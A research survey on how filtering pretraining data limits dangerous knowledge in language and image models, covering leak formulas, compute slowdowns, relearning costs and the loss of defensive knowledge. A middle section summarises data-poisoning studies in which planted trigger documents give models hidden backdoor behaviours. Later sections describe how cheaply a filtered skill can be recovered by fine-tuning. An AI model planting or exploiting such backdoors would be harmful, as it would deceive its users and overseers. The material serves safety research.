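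The models were compared at equal background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill, escaping from check. A larger or longer-trained model is better at most things, including escaping from check, so matching the background loss shows whether a model is worse at escaping than its grasp of the rest of chess would suggest.

As described earlier, small chess models with a tenth of the check examples caught up only after their background loss fell by 0.40. Across models from 9.7 million to 3 billion weights and several target scores, this delay ranged from 0.29 to 0.49. It hardly depended on model size, changing by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in weights, so small models could be used to estimate the delay in large ones. On web text, Marosi and Antal measured the delays of six skills in models with 60 million to a billion weights and used them to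 predict the delays at 7 billion, with an average error of 0.058.

### A formula for the deficit

Their formula for the size of the deficit starts from a simple picture. When a model chooses a move in check, its prediction combines what the check examples taught with what the rest of the corpus taught. Keeping only a fraction f of the examples reduces the weight of the first part. The odds of a legal escape (the probability of a legal move divided by the probability of an unsafe one) then lie on a straight line between two extremes:

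odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to a model that trained on all the examples and odds(0) to one that trained on none, both at the same background loss. Now define a quantity τ by

τ / (1 + τ) = odds(0) / odds(1)

τ measures what the rest of the corpus teaches, in units of what the skill's own examples add. If τ is 0.15, the rest of the corpus is worth 15 per cent of the full set of examples. Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

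shift in log-odds = ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

With a residual share of 3 per cent and τ = 0.15, the shift is ln(0.18 / 1.15), or about −1.9. With τ = 0.015, it is ln(0.045 / 1.015), or about −3.1. If the fully trained model gives legal moves a probability of 95 per cent in some position, the first shift would lower that to 75 per cent and the second to 46 per cent.

| Residual share | Shift when τ = 0.15 | Shift when τ = 0.015 |
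|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 3% | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| 1% | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| 0 | −2.0 | −4.2 |

The two values of τ come from the chess models at different stages of training. τ was about 0.15 early on, at a background loss of 2.8, and fell to about 0.015 at a loss of 1.85. It fell because the odds of the models trained on all the check examples grew fivefold over that stretch, while the odds of the models trained on none grew by 50%.

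The effect of a leak therefore depends on its size relative to τ. Early in training, a filter that lets through 3 per cent does nearly as well as a perfect one, because the model learns more from the rest of the corpus than from the leak. Later, the same leak triples the model's odds of success compared with perfect filtering. A better model falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart, but it also learns more from the text the filter missed.

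These shifts apply to single positions. The average score over many positions moves only 0.55 to 0.67 times as far, because in some the model is already almost sure to succeed or fail. For models with 64 million weights, trained on text that kept 3 per cent of the check examples, the formula gave an average shift of −1.75, and Marosi and Antal measured −1.88.

### Where the formula fits poorly

The formula is accurate for chess, even though nobody fitted it to the partly trained models. Its typical error was 0.04 for 15 models with 9.7 million weights and 0.09 for larger models whose training data kept as little as 1 per cent of the examples. It also worked for naming countries' capitals in 7-billion-weight models whose training data kept 30 per cent of the relevant tokens. The error there was 0.14, less than half the difference between runs with two random seeds.

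The formula did worse on six other skills. The error was 0.26 for matching verbs to their subjects, 0.80 for closing rings in molecules and 1.71 for one bracket-matching skill, where the predicted odds were off by a factor of more than five. Fitting the formula separately to each skill reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42, but a formula fitted to the results doesn't predict them. The errors may come partly from the derivation's assumption that withholding examples changes what a model predicts at a position but not how it represents that position.

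For three of the six skills, the model learned nothing measurable from the rest of the corpus, and the true deficit was larger than the formula's estimate. The same might be true of obscure facts about a virus, since ordinary text offers few clues to them. If so, the formula would underestimate the effect of a biothreat filter.

At the other extreme, Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on the 9 per cent of games in which neither player is ever in check. When a player was in check, these models put only about half of their probability on legal replies. But among the legal replies, they ranked the move actually played highest in 65 to 68 per cent of positions, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models and 29 per cent for random choice. The filtered models had learned from ordinary play which moves are good, but mostly hadn't learned that a check must be answered.

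Much of this knowledge came from closely related positions, where a player is not in check but could expose the king by moving the wrong piece. Withholding those positions as well cut τ by 63 per cent, whereas withholding random positions cut it roughly in proportion to the number withheld. A developer could likewise strengthen a filter's effect by extending it to neighbouring subjects, but the model would lose knowledge of those subjects too.

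### Rust filtered to 3 per cent

Most developers delete whole documents, so Marosi and Antal also tested deletion. In chess, deleting games that contain a check caused 78 to 87 per cent of the delay that masking caused at the same residual share. The formula was derived for masking, so it may slightly overstate the effect of a document filter.

The web-text comparison used Rust, a programming language that made up 0.22 per cent of the corpus. One 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the full corpus, and another was trained after Rust documents were deleted until about 3 per cent of the Rust text remained, some 259,000 tokens. At equal background loss, the filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for the unfiltered one. Of the short programs each model wrote, 18 per cent of the filtered model's compiled, against 45 per cent of the unfiltered model's.

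The 259,000 leaked tokens probably account for only a small part of the model's 52 per cent accuracy. A 300-million-weight model trained without any Rust documents still scored 45 per cent, against 70 per cent for its counterpart trained on unfiltered text. Other programming languages share many of Rust's terms, and the test documents contain hints.

The effect of the same residual share varied widely by subject. In billion-parameter models filtered to 3 per cent, the delay in background loss was 0.29 for Chinese, 0.62 for astronomy and 0.97 for Rust. Some subjects were also harder to filter. A simple classifier based on word sequences could reduce Chinese to 1 per cent and Rust to 3 per cent, but astronomy only to 10 per cent. To go lower, the researchers deleted documents using the reference labels they had made for scoring the filter. Chinese characters and Rust syntax are easy to recognise,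 but few of the subjects that worry developers have such clear markers.

All these large models were early in training. The Rust pair trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, while the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are about the same size, trained on 550 billion. If τ keeps falling as it did in chess, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models would be wider after a full training run.

### How fast a withheld skill returns

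Marosi and Antal also put the missing examples back and counted how many tokens a model needed to reach a set score, compared with a new model of the same size. Their best-trained chess models needed less than 1 per cent as many tokens as new models. Counting the 50 preparatory training steps, which contained no check examples, raises the figure to between 3 and 7.5 per cent.

To test whether a well-trained model learns anything quickly, the researchers relabelled the moves to create a false rule that was as hard to learn from scratch as the true one. The same partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one, so they evidently had a head start on this particular skill.

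The head start grew as training went on. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on text without the capitals of countries, then given the missing text at different checkpoints. From the three earliest checkpoints, it did not reach the target score within the tokens allowed. From the next two, it needed between 11 and 22 per cent of the tokens needed by a model learning from scratch, and from the last, less than 2 per cent. A better model thus has a larger deficit while the text is missing but closes it faster once the text is restored.

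The filtered model picked up Rust terms faster than it learned to write Rust programs that compile, so testing only vocabulary would have suggested too early that the skill was back. When the model went back to ordinary web text, it closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, about 2 per cent of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach that accuracy. At Rust's usual frequency, that much web text contains about 21,000 tokens of Rust. But the share of the model's programs that compiled stayed between 16 and 20 per cent for the first 126 million tokens and reached 37 per cent after 500 million, close to the unfiltered model's 41.

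Leaked text also reduces the training a model needs to learn a filtered skill later. Chess models trained on data that kept 3 per cent of the check examples needed a quarter as much further training as models trained on data that kept none, though this estimate rests on two models. The difference was larger for models that had learned to escape from check and then lost the skill, whether through unlearning or because the examples stopped. Models that had never learned it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as these models did.

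These quick recoveries are hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models still trailed after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens was only 0.055 per cent of those models' pretraining, while their own Rust test reached 13 per cent. That comparison is misleading because the biology papers were all on the missing subject, while the web text in the Rust test contained only about a million tokens of Rust. A more likely reason is that the tests differ, since answering exam questions on virology may be closer to writing a working program than to predicting the next Rust term.

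*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that larger filtered models learned faster per update but started further behind, so they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to catch up. Even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in computing. In the same experiments, widening the filter from the proteins of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 42 times as many entries, but the loss gap on viral proteins grew only by a factor of 1.6. Most of the effect came from one family of viruses, which the narrow filter already covered and which the unfiltered models predicted best.

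### From recall to residual share

A developer knows a filter's recall, not its residual share, and the two can be far apart. When a filter deletes no harmless documents, the earlier formula for the residual share reduces to

f = (1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Here f is the residual share, r is the recall and p is the share of the text in target documents. The numerator is the target text that the filter misses, and the denominator is the text that it keeps, both as shares of the original corpus. The formula still holds if the deleted documents are replaced with new ones that have passed the same filter, because the proportions stay the same. When the subject is rare, pr is close to zero and the residual share is approximately the missed text's share of the original corpus. When nearly all the text is on the subject, the small fraction that the filter misses makes up a large part of the final corpus,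 even after replacement. The table shows the residual share at 97 per cent recall.

| Share of text in target documents | Residual share at 97% recall | Recall needed for a 3% residual share | Text to screen for each token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 98.5% | 1.9 |
| 94.2% | 35% | 99.8% | 11.6 |

The last row describes chess. About 91 per cent of the games contain a check, and these games hold 94.2 per cent of the moves because they are longer. A filter that catches 97 of every 100 games with a check still leaves more than a third of the original density of checks. To reduce it to 3 per cent of the original, the filter could miss only about one in 550 of these games. A filter for biothreat text falls near the top of the table, while one for any mention of a person would fall near the bottom.

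The formula assumes that the missed documents contain as much about the subject as the ones the filter caught. Real filters tend to miss passing mentions, and when they do, the true residual share is lower. They can also miss whole documents in unfamiliar wording or another language, and a model may learn as much from those as from the documents the filter caught.

### Unsafe images: the proportion matters

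In *No Safe Dose*, a dose-response study of image generators' behaviour, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-weight model on seven collections of pictures and captions. They then gave each trained version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to draw out violence, nudity or other unsafe content, and had a classifier judge the resulting images.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting copies | Unsafe output |
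|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

With provocative prompts, unsafe output rose from 16.6 per cent when the training collection had no unsafe images to 26.4 per cent when they made up 9.6 per cent of it. A small share of unsafe images caused most of this increase. Halving the usual share, to 0.6 per cent, achieved little more than a third of the reduction in unsafe output that came from removing them all. With ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time.

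The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When 96,000 unsafe images were mixed into 8 million images, 20.6 per cent of the output was unsafe. When the same 96,000 were mixed into one million, the figure rose to 26.2 per cent. With the proportion held at 1.2 per cent, cutting the collection from 8 million images to one million made no significant difference. The smallest collection led to more unsafe output than the largest, although it had only 1,200 unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety.

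The difference in unsafe output might be due to repetition rather than to the proportion of unsafe images. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 25.6 million image viewings, so a model with a smaller collection saw each picture more often. The 96,000 unsafe images came up about 310,000 times in the large collection and 2.5 million times in the small one. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training the model with 0.6 per cent unsafe images for twice as long. This doubled its viewings of unsafe images, but its unsafe output only rose from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. That is good evidence that proportion explains the difference, although it comes from one run, and the researchers limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

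Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate of unsafe output only to 13.6 per cent. The generator can apparently combine harmless elements into unsafe images, much as the chess models worked out replies to check from ordinary play. The rate for the fully filtered model is also the least certain number in the study. Across five training seeds, its average ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent, while the model trained with 1.2 per cent unsafe images stayed within half a percentage point of 21.8 per cent.

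### Planted behaviour: the count matters

An experiment on data poisoning seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents an attacker would have to add to a training corpus to give a model a hidden behaviour. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each set-up and proportionally more clean text for larger models.

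Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce nonsense after a trigger but write normally without it. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, but this more than twentyfold difference had almost no effect on the result. The researchers found the same pattern with a trigger that switches a model from English to German, and when they planted harmful answers during fine-tuning.

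Both results can be true because the trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so billions of extra clean tokens don't weaken the evidence about what should follow it. A prompt for a violent picture, by contrast, resembles the captions of many harmless pictures. Safe and unsafe images therefore influence the output in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on how many there are of each. The same reasoning underlies the chess formula, in which a prediction averages over all the training examples that the model treats as similar. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

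A fine-tuning experiment in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained a model to be generally fond of Catholicism instead of to respond to a trigger. Using 2,000 altered examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000, so the proportion of altered examples decided the outcome.

Whether a model learns leaked facts can depend on how many there are to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies of 320,000 people made up a fifth of the mix, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when their share rose above roughly 30 per cent. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its capacity for common patterns in web text, and it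 learns rare facts only once they come up often enough. A single trigger takes up almost no capacity, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

Larger models need less leaked text to learn what the filter was meant to remove. A large model could therefore learn a good deal from a leak that has no effect on a small one, so a filter tested only on small models might look safer than it is.

A planted behaviour may not last, however. Souly and colleagues saw the language switch weaken slowly with further training on clean text, and they did not test whether their triggers would survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when planted text made up 0.01 per cent of the corpus or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after full post-training. The effect of leaked exam questions can also fade. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*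 (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found that the boost to test scores could shrink almost to nothing after 25 billion tokens of clean text, but that post-training brought some of it back. If the leak happens late in pretraining, such as during midtraining, its effect has less time to fade.

The distinction between the share and the number of leaked documents matters most when the corpus grows. Using the same filter on ten times as much text keeps the share constant but lets through ten times as many target documents. This should make little difference to a broad tendency such as rudeness, but it could make a large difference to a precise fact, such as the conditions for growing a particular virus, because few other documents would teach the model a different answer. The figure of 250 documents is not a general limit for leaks, because the planted documents all taught one simple behaviour, while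 250 stray virology papers would cover thousands of separate facts, many of them mentioned only once.

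## How model size and the unit of measurement change the result

Most filtering experiments use models far smaller than the ones that worry people, so it matters how their results change with size. In the most detailed test of this, Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and for their largest model they report a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. This figure can't be compared directly with the drop of 8 to 13 points in Deep Ignorance, because the two are in different units.

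### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford chose to filter medical text because models this small learn too little about weapons for a filter to make a visible difference. They based their definition of medical text mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used as tests. It covered symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychology, public health or childcare. A filter designed around the test used to evaluate it will probably look somewhat better than one with an independent definition.

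The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. The largest model therefore trained on about 36 billion tokens.

Medical words were scattered across the corpus, and 77 per cent of documents contained at least one. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the rest, which is the argument for filtering individual tokens instead.

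Nobody had a large set of token labels, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They had Claude describe the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B and pick out the medical ones, of which about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which uses the text on both sides of a token to distinguish, for example, a biological virus from a computer virus. Its F1 on web pages was 0.89.

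The comparison of token filtering and document filtering at different strengths used models with 521 million weights, trained on text from which the filter had removed between 3 and 50 per cent of tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did. Very strict thresholds made the models worse at everything.

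### How to calculate a compute slowdown

The effective compute slowdown converts a difference in loss into a difference in computing. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their medical loss against the computing each had used, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. They then took a filtered model's medical loss and read off how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

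slowdown = computing used by the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

The table shows an invented example.

| Computing used | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.89 | 3.40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 3.06 | 23 |

With 100 units of computing, the filtered model reaches a loss of 3.40. The unfiltered model got there with 10 units, so the slowdown is 10. With 1,000 units the filtered loss is 3.06, which falls between two unfiltered runs, and the matching amount of computing C comes from a straight line between them on the logarithmic plot:

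log₁₀ C = 1 + (ln 3.40 − ln 3.06) / (ln 3.40 − ln 2.89) ≈ 1.65

C is therefore about 44 units, and 1,000 / 44 gives a slowdown of 23.

The slowdown grows because the two losses fall at different rates, by 15 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing without the filter and by 10 per cent with it. If the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^−α and the filtered loss to C^−β, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

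In the example the exponent is 0.35, so the slowdown slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in real models. As computing increased, loss on medical text fell more slowly for models trained on filtered text than for those trained on unfiltered text.

At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal, in the version with blank markers, gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. When training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, the computing needed for training grows with the square of that number, so a thirtyfold slowdown corresponds to a model 5.5 times smaller. By this measure, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

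The second of those sizes is smaller than the smallest model in the series, which has 61 million weights. Compute increases only about 890-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Unless Rathi and Radford also used a smaller unfiltered model, they must have extended the curve beyond their data to get 7,000, which makes that figure much less certain than the 30.

Slowdowns also tend to be large because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. In the example, an 18 per cent higher loss amounts to a tenfold slowdown. Token removal has an advantage on this measure because the model was never trained to predict words like "catheter".

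### One gap in several units

Rathi and Radford tested the same 1.8-billion-weight models in other ways, and the difference between the two kinds of filtering varied greatly from test to test.

| Measure | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on two medical exams | Near chance | Near chance |
| Effective compute slowdown | About 30 times | Over 7,000 times |
| Unfiltered model with the same medical loss | 330 million weights | 22 million weights |
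| Fine-tuning text needed to catch up, compared with an unlearned model | 1.5 times | 13 times |

The slowdown is more than 200 times as large for token removal, but undoing it takes only about nine times as much fine-tuning. The two models did about equally badly on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The token-filtered model did worse on questions from the American medical licensing exam and on the medical part of MMLU, but scores near chance can't drop much further. Neither model did noticeably worse on subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

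Free-form answers show more of the difference. Rathi and Radford report in one place that token filtering made answers to health questions 10 times less correct, and in another that it made them up to 20 times less correct. Document filtering had a milder effect, but the document-filtered model could still be badly wrong. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it said that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F.

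The choice of unit matters in the biothreat experiments too. The strong filter in Deep Ignorance lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on the Robust subset and 11.9 on the cloze subset. The drops are similar in points, but the first is about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing and the second is all of it. The compute slowdown can't be estimated, because that requires a curve of unfiltered models of different sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size.

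Accuracy is the easiest unit to understand, and the share of the lead over chance allows a rough comparison between tests, but unlike loss, both have a floor at chance. A slowdown is most useful to a developer, who can measure a filter's benefits and drawbacks in the same unit, training compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion for an alternative to filtering that confines a subject to a few deletable weights. The method caused a small rise in general loss, equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute. The amount of fine-tuning needed to catch up is more relevant to anyone worried about a released model, but it depends heavily on what counts as catching up.

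### Three tests of catching up

Published figures for the text a filtered model needs to catch up differ by a factor of thousands.

| Experiment | Model size | Finishing line | Target text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | Unfiltered model's scores on biothreat exams | 300 million tokens, not reached |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens |
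| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers from PubMed | 0.10 million tokens |

Filtering appears to resist attack in the first row but hardly at all in the last. These results do not contradict each other, because the models, subjects and criteria for a successful attack all differ. A model needs particular facts to do well on an exam, but it can lower its loss on medical papers just by learning their style.

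The last two rows both use loss but differ by a factor of more than 800, most likely because the unfiltered models had been trained on different amounts of text like the test material. Shilov and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion tokens, so its training data included about 137 million tokens of the same kind of article used in the test. The filtered models needed roughly 60 per cent of that amount or more to match its loss. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was trained on educational web pages, which probably included few papers like those in the test, while the filtered model was fine-tuned on exactly such papers, so the unfiltered model's loss was much easier to match. The attackers in *DETER* also used whichever learning rate reached that loss soonest.

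These figures don't measure how much text an attacker would need to make a model dangerous. That measurement would need a level of useful skill as its endpoint, and an unfiltered model of this size is well below that level.

### Noisy labels and a late start

A real filter for dangerous text would probably be less accurate than one for medicine. To find out how much this matters, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share r of their classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. The classifier was 89 per cent accurate to begin with, which gives a total error rate of

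error = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error from 11 to about 19 per cent. The first extra errors reduced the slowdown sharply and later ones reduced it less, much as the first few leaked examples matter most in the dose-response studies. But random flips let through some text of every kind, while a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds repeatedly.

A poor classifier can still make a strong filter if the threshold is strict enough. It removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford saw this trend in models of up to 521 million weights, though the strictly filtered models still performed worse in all areas.

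The slowdown also depended on when filtering began, shrinking by about a factor of ten when the first 40 per cent of training was unfiltered. A developer who filters only the later stages should therefore expect a much smaller slowdown than one who filters from the start.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may still answer medical questions, and its answers will be worse than no answer. A developer would want it to refuse, but people have long worried that a model has to understand a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-weight chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests as usual. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

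On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical words visible, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

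Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which takes no medical knowledge. This would also explain the trouble with document filtering, because that model had seen medical words in the remaining documents, which made those words a weaker signal. In another test that fits this explanation, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in the token-filtered models. Such a model could refuse all medical questions, but it might struggle to refuse questions about dangerous viruses while answering questions about strokes.

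### Whether filtering works better on larger models

In the runs so far, both document and token filtering caused larger slowdowns in larger models. Marosi and Antal attribute both this trend and the easier relearning to the general progress a model makes on the rest of its text.

A gap can widen even while both models improve. Rathi and Radford's filtered models improved at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. In the invented example, the unfiltered model reaches a loss of 2.89 with 100 units of computing, and the filtered model needs about 3,500 to match it. Someone worried about misuse wants to know whether the filtered model will pass a dangerous level of skill, but a widening gap doesn't show that. It shows that filtering delays the skill by more and more, which is useful if nobody trains a filtered model large enough to make up the delay.

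Larger models may make up for the filtered text partly by learning from the documents that the filter missed. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its simplified model, each feature a network could learn has a value, equal to how often a task comes up multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. A network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable. Suppose a common task makes up 10 per cent of the data and has three features, which help by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, while a rare task makes up 1 per cent and has one feature, which helps by 0.5.

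| Feature | Value without a filter | Value if 3% of the rare task remains |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Common task, second | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rare task | 0.005 | 0.00015 |
| Common task, third | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Without filtering, a network with room for three features learns the rare task. Filtering makes that task the network's lowest priority, so the network needs room for four features to learn it. A larger network can therefore still learn a subject after filtering has lowered its priority.

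Huang and colleagues also found that small networks forget rare material between encounters. When a rare task appeared only once every 1,280 steps, a small network learned a little each time, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks kept more of it and built on it. The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with a few invented tasks, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

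Two other studies allow a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to cancel out a filter. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. This threshold was inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If a filter leaves 3 per cent of a subject's text, each fact becomes 33 times rarer, and a model about 21 times larger would still learn it.

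In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) get a lower figure. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked which were real. Among the Llama models, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the quality score by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across model families, a tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised it by only 0.08. On those figures, a model 3.5 times larger would make up for the loss of 97 per cent of the text on a topic.

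Both estimates are crude. Invented biographies differ from virology, and topics with more publications also have more for a model to know, which probably makes frequency look less important than it is. If either relation held for dangerous facts, a filtered model with between 25 and 150 billion weights would recall about as much as an unfiltered model with 7 billion, but far less than an unfiltered model of its own size.

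Shilov and colleagues also conclude that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite Souly and colleagues' work on planted triggers, which is weak evidence about scientific text that gets through a filter, but the estimates above suggest the same conclusion.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the effect of filtering could be U-shaped, so that sufficiently capable models learn a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed, or from examples that a search tool finds. They think filtering would still be useful, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to work through the subject in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. No published experiment on filtering dangerous content has shown such a reversal, but Mohri and colleagues found one with quality filters, which helped small models and hurt sufficiently large ones.

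Whether larger models relearn more easily also depends on the unit. Rathi and Radford report that catching up takes a smaller share of the pretraining tokens as models grow, and always less than 0.2 per cent. But larger models are pretrained on more tokens, so the share would fall even if the amount of fine-tuning text stayed the same. In *DETER*, the text needed to undo document filtering fell only from 0.13 million tokens at 113 million weights to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, while pretraining grew ninefold, so most of the fall in the share comes from the longer pretraining. For token filtering, the amount of text needed rose slightly, although the filter was also a little stricter at the largest size. An attacker needs a certain amount of text, whatever share of pretraining it represents, and on these figures that amount is tiny and changes little with model size.

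### How far the tests are from current models

The largest published comparisons of filtered and unfiltered language models appear to have about 7 billion weights. Smith and colleagues tested an open model with 405 billion, which is 59 times as many, and the companies behind the leading closed models do not say how large theirs are. Training compute gives a better idea of the distance. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token:

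computing ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The last column compares each study's largest run with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Mohri and colleagues use as an estimate for the largest pretraining runs.

| Study | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Largest runs use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marosi and Antal, Rust | 7 billion | Under 4 billion | Under 2 × 10²⁰ | Over 3 million times more |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million times more |
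| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 25,000 times more |
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 22,000 times more |

Marosi and Antal's model has nearly four times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's but was trained with less than half the compute, so it does not really extend the trend to larger scales. Souly and colleagues trained models with more than 7 billion parameters, but they planted a behaviour rather than filtering out a subject. Deep Ignorance is the closest to current practice, but it covers only one model size. The evidence that filtering becomes more effective with scale therefore comes almost entirely from training runs at least a million times smaller than the largest training runs.

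A useful next step could be to compare filtered and unfiltered models below frontier size, for example at 70 billion weights. Training one such model on 20 tokens per weight takes about 26 times as much compute as a Deep Ignorance run, or roughly 400,000 chip-hours on the same hardware. The pair would need about 800,000 chip-hours, close to what the *DataDecide* project used for its 1,050 small models.

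## Harmless and defensive abilities lost to filtering

A filter that makes a model worse at a dangerous subject can also make it worse at useful ones. This loss matters most to people who do defensive work, such as vaccine developers, network defenders and content moderators, because they need much of the same knowledge as people who want to cause harm.

### Where the loss comes from

Some of the loss comes from false positives, the documents a filter deletes by mistake. Most of these are on subjects close to the filter's target. A toxicity filter, for example, can delete text about the people that toxic writing attacks. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites an earlier study that linked the filtering of C4 to a fall in terms naming groups vulnerable to discrimination. The original C4 excluded every page containing any word from a list of obscenities, and such a list cannot distinguish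 abuse from, say, sexual health advice. A better classifier would make fewer of these mistakes.

A filter that correctly removes a harmful document also removes the harmless passages in it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that highly toxic documents were 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4, and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources. These documents also scored higher for writing quality, perhaps because many books combine careful prose with swearing and sex. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents preserves more of the harmless text.

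A more accurate filter does not help when attackers and defenders need the same fact. One WMDP-Bio question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist also needs to know. A filter that removes every statement of this fact withholds it from the gene therapist too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the problem as one of access, and proposes giving trusted users a model with abilities that other users' models lack.

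### A ladder of subjects

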